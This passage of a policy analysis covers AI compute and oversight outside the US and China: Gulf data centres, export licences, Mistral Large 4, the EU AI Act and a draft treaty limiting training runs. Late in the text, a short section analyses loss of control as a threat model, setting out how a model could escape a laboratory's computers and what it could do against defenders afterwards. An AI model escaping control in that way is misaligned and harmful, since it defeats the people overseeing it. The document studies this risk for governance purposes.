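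Most of the capacity is for American companies. The US–UAE framework of 2025 allowed for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that Nvidia's first licence under the deal covered only chips for American operators and none for G42. American customers are also expected to use and resell the computing power from G42's site, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

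The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has changed the plan. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Sources told Reuters the first gigawatt would go ahead with added protection, but the UAE would probably spread the rest of the campus across the country. Officials are considering putting some of it underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

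Dispersal would protect the chips from missiles, but a network of partly buried sites would be harder for inspectors to watch than a single campus. The war also strengthened the UAE's case in Washington. The Commerce Department relaxed its export controls in July partly because the UAE had helped during the American campaign against Iran.

### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. It hopes to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Semafor reports that the company is aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034.

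The existing capacity is much smaller. By the end of August 2026, HUMAIN was serving customers from a system built with chips from the American designer AMD, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips, to be installed from the last quarter of 2026 into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That month HUMAIN was still looking for a contractor to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports.

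On 8 November, HUMAIN signed two loans that together fund far more electricity capacity than the chips they pay for will use. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that will use about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for grid connections that could supply a gigawatt, 40 times as much. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that electricity will soon be scarcer than chips.

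American companies are also important customers. An unnamed US customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that the video start-up Luma AI is the first customer for a 100-megawatt site that HUMAIN is building with AMD and Cisco, and that HUMAIN plans a 500-megawatt site with xAI.

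### What 35,000 chips amount to

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but does not list them. Chavez, writing a month earlier, expected licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require usage logs, audits and a right of inspection for US officials. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the department to publish the conditions so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what they had to meet.

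By Nvidia's ratings, a GB300 does about 2.5 times as many basic calculations per second as an H100. Each company's allowance is therefore about 87,500 H100-equivalents. Soliman also estimates that a gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 of these chips, which makes it possible to convert the Emirati plans in the same way:

| Capacity | GB300 chips | H100-equivalents | Share of world total at end of 2025 | Multiple of Horinger |
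|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's 2025 allowance | 35,000 | 87,500 | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | 100,000 | 250,000 | 1.3% | 3 |
| All of Stargate UAE (1 gigawatt) | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 6% | 15 |
| The whole campus (5 gigawatts) | 2.5 million | 6.25 million | 31% | 77 |

The last column compares each amount with Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The lower rows overstate the future shares, because the world total will have grown several times before anyone finishes a five-gigawatt campus. Even the 0.4% share would shrink to about 0.2% by the end of 2026 if Nvidia ships as much as Epoch AI expects.

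Rankings that place the UAE second in the world for AI computing power, ahead of China, can do so only by adding planned capacity to installed capacity. The full Abu Dhabi campus would have more than three times as much computing power as China had at the end of 2025, but its first 200 megawatts would have only about a seventh of China's total. The UAE also does well on other measures. Microsoft ranks it first for AI adoption, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives it 17.3 points out of 25, just below the level of a "frontier AI power".

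The November 2025 allowance alone would still give either HUMAIN or G42 enough compute to train a model not far behind the frontier, though the company would also need good data and skilled researchers. If one company's 87,500 H100-equivalents worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips did on V3, they could perform 10²⁶ calculations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, in about 39 days. A run the size of V4-Pro's pre-training would take about four days.

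### Who could stop a training run

At least four parties may have some control over a data centre. The owner of the chips can sell them or end a contract. The site's operator can cut off a customer within minutes. The tenant renting the capacity decides what to train and can stop its own training run. The government that licenses exports can refuse new chips, spare parts and repairs, but the chips already in place keep working. A refusal could stop a site from growing over the following years, but it would rarely stop a run that takes 39 days.

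Washington licenses the chips in all four of the deals Chavez compares, so its power over a particular run depends mostly on whether an American company is the operator or the tenant.

| Deal | Owner of the chips | Operator | Main users | Could Washington stop a run quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE) | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft runs the cloud, G42 the building | G42 and Microsoft's customers | Yes, through Microsoft |
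| Stargate UAE | Reportedly G42 | G42 runs the building, American firms the AI systems | Mostly American firms | Yes for American tenants, doubtful for G42 |
| AWS–HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | AWS | AWS runs the cloud; operator of the building undisclosed | HUMAIN and other AWS customers | Yes, through AWS |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Saudi government, companies and universities | No |

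Microsoft's deal with G42 has the most developed safeguards. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a board seat and signed a binding agreement that both governments helped negotiate. G42 must check who its customers are and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of relying on Emirati courts. Since Microsoft runs the cloud, Washington could order it to shut off a user even if G42 objected. However, the agreement seems to cover only systems Microsoft operates, so a G42 model trained on other machines in the same country would fall outside it.

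Stargate UAE had no comparable agreement when Chavez wrote, only a general framework between the governments. If OpenAI trained a dangerous model there, Washington could deal with OpenAI directly, as it would in Texas. For G42's own share of the chips, American officials would have to persuade the Emirati government, whose national security adviser controls the company. They would at least have a good chance of noticing the problem. Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to a system letting American policymakers see whether anyone was misusing its clusters. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres that month.

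HUMAIN is the Saudi partner in both deals, but it controls the chips in only one. In its project with Amazon, HUMAIN will train Saudi models on servers that AWS owns and operates, so AWS could cut it off. Neither company has published a security agreement, and Washington would be relying on its ordinary authority over an American firm. In its project with Nvidia, HUMAIN buys the chips and runs them itself. Saudi officials describe this cluster as a sovereign asset for training national models. Once Nvidia has delivered the hardware, it has little power over a training run. Washington could threaten to withhold the next shipment, which may well be enough to change Saudi behaviour, but HUMAIN could finish the run first.

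Chavez also describes how control can weaken through what he calls drift. An operator licensed for 100,000 chips might add a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each change is small and seems to comply with the rules, so none prompts a new review, but the site ends up much larger than the one American officials assessed. He notes that no American agency is responsible for monitoring how exported AI systems operate, and that even a licence condition gives limited insight into which models people train. The kind of monitoring Helberg described would address this for G42 if it works as promised, but nobody has announced anything similar for HUMAIN.

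### An approved list with an expiry date

In July 2026 the Commerce Department largely stopped licensing shipments to the UAE one by one. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets exporters ship advanced chips without a licence to Emirati government agencies, to G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and to eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or contractors, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

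G42 can therefore buy as many of the most advanced chips as it likes (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN still has to apply because, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern country has the UAE's status.

G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. To keep it, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by then or apply again. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. A sale would largely settle the question of control, because Washington could then give orders to the owner and operator of the UAE's largest sites. If the exemption expired, G42 would have to apply for more chips, but the chips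 it had already installed would keep running.

Critics think Washington gave too much away. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) say it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said in its announcement that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investment with investment in American data centres. That investment brings more compute to the United States, but it does not give American officials more control over the chips in Abu Dhabi. The strongest safeguard in the rule is the April deadline, because G42 has a reason to behave well while it waits for a decision.

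The money also gives the Gulf states some influence over Washington. Chavez warns that Gulf financing could draw American AI companies towards Emirati and Saudi priorities. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026, while funds from the region were reportedly discussing a role in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers*, objects that the royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. These ties do not reduce coverage, but they make Washington less likely to use its power against a valued investor.

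### Chinese chips and Chinese customers

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi argued in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (2025), when the deals were new, that they would strengthen American access to compute and that the United States could manage the risks. Their argument holds as long as the Gulf states stay with American suppliers and customers. The UAE seems committed. Al Otaiba says it is "all in on American tech", and G42 has removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. G42's record still worries some American officials. The Financial Times reported that, during the Biden administration, G42 gave technology to Huawei that US intelligence officials believed later helped extend the range of Chinese air-launched missiles. Saudi Arabia also relies on American technology, but Semafor finds that it has kept warmer ties with Chinese firms.

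Gulf states are unlikely to switch to Chinese chips on a large scale soon, because China has too few to sell. Huawei's expected 2026 output would provide less computing power than one gigawatt of Nvidia GB300s, and Chinese developers want most of it. A Gulf state could still buy a few thousand Huawei chips as a bargaining tool or as insurance against an American cut-off.

Renting to Chinese companies would be easier. Mattone says critics of the July rule fear that G42's capacity could end up serving Beijing. American rules make this difficult. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips wherever it is located. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop such companies from training on rented chips abroad instead.

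If a Chinese developer rented chips in Abu Dhabi, the United States would lose some of its lead in compute, but a bilateral channel would cover almost as much as before. Beijing could hold the developer to an agreement in the Gulf much as it could in Hangzhou. A Saudi site full of Huawei chips would also depend on Beijing for replacements. In both cases, Washington would have less power to act alone and more reason to talk to Beijing.

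The gap in coverage comes from sites that a Gulf company owns, runs and uses for its own models. G42's share of the Emirati quota and HUMAIN's cluster with Nvidia fit this description. The two allowances of November 2025 equal about 0.9% of the world's compute at the end of that year, and G42's share can now grow without a licence for each shipment. Washington can limit that growth by changing its list of approved buyers, but Beijing has no comparable power over sites that run on American chips.

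### Models built in the Gulf

Gulf laboratories have already trained large models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, published the weights of Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek used slightly less compute to train V3, a far stronger model, over a year later, so a shortage of compute was evidently not the only thing holding Abu Dhabi back. The institute trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, so an American company could have stopped the run.

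A laboratory that starts from someone else's weights can skip most of the cost of pre-training and needs far fewer chips. In 2025 the UAE's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think (no relation to Moonshot's Kimi K3), a reasoning model made by further training an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. If a Gulf developer did the same with the best open model of late 2026, it would begin only a few months behind the frontier. Checking open-weight models before publication in China or the United States would therefore also limit what Gulf laboratories can build.

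In its public frontier safety framework of February 2025, G42 promises to test its most capable models for biological threats and offensive hacking, and to apply stricter safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. Few companies outside the United States and China have published anything comparable. But the framework is voluntary, G42 can rewrite it, and it does not bind the Technology Innovation Institute or HUMAIN. The US government could make similar tests a condition of G42's new approval in April 2027.

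## Mistral and other laboratories outside the two countries

Mistral AI, a company in Paris, trains its models in its own European data centres and publishes their weights. On 29 October 2026 it published Mistral Large 4, the strongest model from outside the United States and China. A US–Chinese agreement to check releases would not have applied to it, because neither government has direct authority over Mistral.

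### Mistral Large 4

Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Mistral used some 9,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.05% of the world's total at the end of 2025. G42 and HUMAIN each received permission to buy nine times as many in a single licence.

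If Mistral's chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did on V3, two months of training would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, five times V3's total and somewhat more than DeepSeek needed to pre-train V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $27 million.

Mistral can afford much more than that. In September it raised €3 billion from investors including Samsung, at a valuation of over €21 billion, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026). The €3 billion is about half of what DeepSeek raised in its first outside round.

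Mistral usually publishes its models' weights, including those of Mistral Medium 3.5, which came out in April. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that anyone may download and alter Large 4, but a company that sells it as a service needs a separate licence. That condition protects Mistral's revenue but would not hinder an attacker who runs the model privately.

As a precaution, Mistral launched a hosted preview on 6 October and spent about three weeks testing it with security companies, selected partners and government authorities before releasing the weights. The delay was voluntary, as the shorter ones at Z.ai and Moonshot had been. Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot allowed less than that for K3.

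### How far behind Mistral is

Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 points on its general index in early October, which put it 64th of 225 models. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that no model from outside the United States and China scored higher, but that Chinese open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek did.

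Three weeks later the same preview scored only 25 points, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. About 60% of the new tests are private or have secret answers, so developers cannot easily prepare a model for them. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, and its figures imply that the best model with published weights at the time scored 32. In *Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of the company's models, the finished Large 4 scores 26, while Medium 3.5, which is only six months older, scores 5.

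Raschka's dates for other models give a rough idea of what this means in months. Moonshot's K3 matched a level that closed models had reached by about 23 April. K3 was ahead of Large 4 in October, so closed models must also have passed Large 4's level by 23 April, provided both indexes rank the two models in the same order. Large 4 was therefore at least 189 days, or a little over six months, behind the best American models when its weights came out. It was at least 105 days behind the best Chinese models, counting from K3's launch in mid-July. The true lags could be considerably longer.

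Mistral is closer in programming. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, Large 4 scored 48%, which Mistral calls effectively tied with GLM-5.3, a model released two months earlier. In a blind comparison, human graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time, but they preferred Opus 5.5's to Large 4's 78% of the time. Mistral published that comparison itself, so it deserves less weight than the independent index.

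The security results look even better but are harder to interpret. The preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw, the highest score of any model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Maier concludes that the test partly measures how often a model refuses.

On the wider security index that includes this test, Large 4 scored 51%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 57% and GLM-5.3 36%. Yet in a different test, GLM-5.3 built almost as many working exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. So Large 4's higher score on the index doesn't establish that it can attack as well as Mythos, though it is good evidence that the model is useful to defenders.

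Mistral also reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, more than any other open model it tested. This is an improvement for people who use the model as supplied, but, as Maier points out, the test does not measure how easily a user could train the refusals away.

### Laboratories in other countries

In Downing's ranking, every South Korean, Canadian, Japanese and Israeli model on that index scored below Large 4, so each was probably at least six months behind the American frontier in October. The 15 leading models that Artificial Analysis compared field by field in early November were all American or Chinese.

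| Country | Laboratory | Scale or funding | Are weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | LG AI Research | K-EXAONE, 236 billion parameters (2026) | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | Command A, 111 billion parameters; raised $500 million in August 2025 | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Raised ¥20 billion in November 2025 | For some models |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.5 Large, 398 billion parameters (2024) | Yes |

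South Korea has the most organised effort. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, including LG's, to build national models, and offered them computing power and data. Sakana has taken a cheaper route and is best known for combining existing models, so its progress depends partly on what other laboratories publish. All four laboratories have far less money than Mistral. Limits on open weights in the United States and China would slow any of them that build on others' models.

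Some newer companies have raised large sums before selling anything. In 2026, Yann LeCun's AMI Labs in Paris and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence in London each raised about $1 billion. LeCun had been Meta's chief AI scientist, and Silver had led the work on Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in California and Tel Aviv, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product.

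These start-ups matter because they are taking a different approach from the leaders. LeCun wants models that learn how the physical world behaves, and Silver wants systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. If either approach worked much better than current methods, a laboratory in Paris or London could move from far behind to the front without first matching Large 4. This is unlikely in any given year, and fully exploiting a successful method would still require many chips. But an estimate of risk based on today's lags leaves out this possibility.

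Google DeepMind is already at the frontier. It has its headquarters in London but is owned by Alphabet, an American company, and its models are credited to different countries in different data sets. Epoch AI lists the United Kingdom as the country for Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind's leading model of November 2025. In a separate comparison of the United States and China, it counts every frontier model since 2023 as American.

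Washington can bind DeepMind through its parent company, Alphabet, so a US–China agreement could cover the laboratory even though it is in London. Britain also has authority over the researchers and offices there, which Parliament could use to require tests or incident reports. Britain has preferred cooperation so far, and set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without the power to make companies hand over models. If Washington and Beijing agreed on rules for research inside laboratories, American officials would probably want British help to inspect DeepMind and would have a good chance of getting it.

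### Whether being behind makes a laboratory harmless

Some dangers begin once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. A model that can write an exploit for an unpatched browser is dangerous to that browser's users even if much better models exist. A laboratory's lag behind the leaders delays such a danger but does not prevent it.

Other dangers come only from a model that is ahead of the others. For example, a system could take control of important infrastructure if no other system were good enough to detect or stop it. A laboratory that always stays six months behind may never build such a system, because governments and companies will already have stronger models to use against it.

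The danger of misuse for hacking mostly begins at a fixed level of capability, but better defences can raise that level. Suppose defenders need a time *d* to use the leaders' latest abilities, for instance to find flaws and install the repairs. The lag *L* protects them only if *d* is shorter, so that they finish before the follower's model arrives. Barry's figure of six to seven months for open models is ample time to update a phone, but many hospitals and factories run old software for years.

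Some attacks also leave defenders much less time than *L*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 turned published repairs into working exploits for six versions of Firefox. Defenders may have only days to install each new repair before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, and a model months behind the frontier can still produce an exploit in that time.

Mistral's lag therefore sets a limit on how much a joint American and Chinese check on open weights could achieve. If both governments had blocked every model stronger than Large 4, the best downloadable model on 3 December would have been at least 224 days behind the frontier. The actual best, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, so the governments would have gained at least 131 days on general ability. A Chinese check alone would have gained 84 days, because Amazon's Ergo would still have been available. The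 gain in programming would have been much smaller, since Large 4 was level with GLM-5.3.

Only Mistral is currently close enough to the frontier to undo a joint US–China check soon. If the two governments brought in France or the European Union, they could considerably extend the time before an outside laboratory undid the check, without waiting for every other country to join.

Loss of control is harder to classify because it combines both kinds of danger. To escape a laboratory's computers, a model needs a fixed level of ability, set by that laboratory's security. Followers' models will reach that level in time, perhaps with fewer safety staff overseeing them than the leaders have. What a model can do after it escapes depends much more on who opposes it. The first system capable of escape would face defenders who had never dealt with one, while a similar system six months later would face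 people with stronger models and some experience.

The leaders therefore probably account for most of the catastrophic risk from loss of control, as the coverage claim assumes. Followers account for some of it, and their share would be larger if an escaped model could do irreversible damage before stronger systems had time to respond, for example by helping to release a pathogen.

### Compute in third countries by 2031

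*Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, suggests that the United States and China will keep most of the world's compute. It projects that in 2031 Europe will have slightly more than 5%, China about 15%, and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%, which leaves a little under 70% for the United States. The American and Chinese shares would total about 84%, close to their 82% in 2026.

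The forecast measures compute by the electricity that AI data centres can use. It puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and around 370 by 2031. Yearly growth would slow from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips would be scarce. These assumptions draw on work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The project added up the capacity of known and announced data centres in Europe, which comes to about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. France would have 37% of the total. These figures could be too high, because they assume that companies build most of what they have announced, or too low, because they may leave out projects that nobody has made public.

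The evidence for the rest of the world's figure is weaker. The forecast lists large projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that total almost 24 gigawatts, about 6.5% of 370 gigawatts. To reach 11%, other countries or smaller sites would have to supply another 17 gigawatts. The Chinese share is uncertain for a different reason. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's share today is about 11% when measured in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, based on the same ownership data.

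Third countries' share hardly changes in this forecast, but 16% of 370 gigawatts is about 59 gigawatts, twice what the whole world had at the start of 2026. This growth matters for dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability. If 2026's chips were enough to train a dangerous model, third countries would have more than enough in 2031. For a danger that exists only at the frontier, their share matters more, and its steadiness favours the duopoly argument.

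The forecast also has an alternative version in which the EU and its neighbours adopt a much more ambitious policy than the default assumes. They reach a 15% share, mostly taken from the American share, which falls by about nine percentage points. The project clearly hopes for this outcome, and argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with that much compute.

### What Brussels can require

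The EU can also bind frontier developers, although proponents of the duopoly argument tend to treat Washington and Beijing as the only governments that can. Its AI Act of 2024, the clearest counterexample, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk, a threshold one-tenth of that in the American order of 2023. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts some open models from paperwork, but not from these duties.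 Large 4 is over the threshold by the estimate above, so the EU already has the authority over Mistral that Washington and Beijing lack.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

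These powers were only four months old in early December 2026, and a case against a large company can take years. The Commission took more than six years to decide its competition case over Google's shopping service. Developers have still had reasons to comply early. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed a voluntary code in 2025 on how to meet the Act's requirements, while Meta refused.

American political pressure could slow enforcement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission has to weigh that threat whenever it considers a large fine.

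The Act works best against misuse of hosted models, because a developer that wants European customers has to keep meeting its conditions. It has less force over a foreign company that publishes weights without doing business in Europe. It is also weak on loss of control during development, since it generally exempts research before a model reaches the market. For example, a laboratory in California could train a dangerous model and run it only on its own computers.

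South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also places safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including foreign ones. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so it is a much weaker incentive for a large American company than a fine of 3% of turnover.

Washington could bind American developers itself, so European law does not bring any more of them under regulation. European law matters more if Washington chooses not to act, because an American company may find it simpler to test a model once for every market than to keep a less carefully tested version for customers at home.

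### What Washington can withhold

Europe's power over American developers depends on their wanting to sell there, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it can stop them from doing so. Less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, Washington ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. Washington also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026), calls this a stark reminder of how much other countries depend on American decisions.

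The US government later lifted both restrictions. According to Lawfare, the order to Anthropic came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July. Even so, the US government acted within days and with immediate effect, whereas the EU must investigate before it can fine anyone. The AI Act can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it cannot make an American company offer one there against US government orders.

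Winter-Levy and his colleagues do not assume that this dependence will last. They think it will vary with how fast the frontier advances and how large the gap is between the best models and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. They combine these two variables into four scenarios.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

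In the Chokepoint World scenario, more compute keeps producing dramatic gains, the leading laboratories learn to prevent distillation, and American export controls hold. The gap between American and Chinese models widens quickly, and the American government has the means and a motive to keep the best systems from foreigners. Laboratories in third countries would pose little danger by comparison. China would matter less too, so the risk would depend mostly on American rules and much less on US–China talks.

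If the leading models are only slightly ahead, other countries could get nearly the same abilities from open models or build them at home. Washington would then lose much of its power to punish countries by withholding access, and more laboratories would be able to publish something dangerous. A channel between the US and Chinese governments would therefore cover less of the risk from misuse.

It is unclear which column describes late 2026. In December, the best open model was only about three months behind the best closed one. But when Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best published weights went from 12 points to 26, according to Le Fil IA. K3.1 Pro has since narrowed that gap. Progress was fast enough that a few months could make a large practical difference, so a country a few months behind might still badly want access to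 the leading models.

Cutting off access also has a drawback for Washington. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. The company also offers a version that it runs entirely itself under European law. The June order gave customers a good reason to pay for that independence, and their money will help a laboratory outside both governments' authority catch up.

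Third countries can also withhold key hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC produces most of those chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Winter-Levy and his colleagues consider such positions valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest threat to a country's standing. The Netherlands has mainly used its position to support American controls on China. Using it against Washington would be much riskier, because ASML's machines contain American parts and its customers include American chipmakers.

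## A draft treaty in which two powers restrain everyone else

Mistral and the Gulf companies would matter less if Washington and Beijing could stop them from training dangerous models. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt worldwide progress towards AI that is far better than humans at every intellectual task until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

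Scher and colleagues do not think restraint by two countries would be enough. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". The first figure agrees with other estimates of the American lead. The second is harder to check. Mistral was at least six months behind the American frontier in October 2026, and perhaps much more, but it might also slow down if it had no stronger models to learn from. Either way, a pause by two countries would end long before the decades they have in mind. Their treaty therefore requires the two powers to recruit or restrain everyone else.

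### Who decides

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each would have a veto. The council would set policy, approve inspections of suspicious sites and appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and checks training runs. It could also amend the treaty by itself. Other countries could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them.

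Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join eventually, attracted by security and access to AI for permitted uses. Countries that hold out would face sanctions. France, for example, would have to stop Mistral from training large models and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and it would have no vote on when the limits end. The council could admit more members, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militarily and economically powerful states will join only if the treaty serves their interests. But each new member would have a veto, and Scher and colleagues want a small council so that it can act quickly.

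### The limits on training and chips

A developer could carry out a training run of up to 10²² calculations without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Larger runs would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models.

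These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the maximum compute, and training Mistral Large 4 probably took about 17 times the maximum. Even Falcon 180B, which a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi published in 2023, would have broken the rule. Third countries would therefore have to give up training models that their laboratories can already train.

The treaty would also require any group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could hardly complete an illegal run.

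An undeclared cluster could still run a dangerous model that someone else had trained. Moonshot's K3 needs about 20 H100s and would have to run in a declared site, but GLM-5.3 has a ninth as many parameters and would fit on fewer than 16. Scher and colleagues, writing before GLM-5.3 came out, warn that once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures. It may already be too late for the treaty to rely on training limits alone to address hacking.

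### How many sites the treaty would have to reach

Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many sites in third countries would need monitoring, but their thresholds imply an upper limit. Third countries have about 18% of the world's AI compute, which would be about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Dividing 3.6 million by the size of a site gives the maximum number of sites of that size. The times in the table come from Scher and colleagues.

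| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Deadline for finding all sites this large | Most such sites possible in third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 36,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 225,000 |

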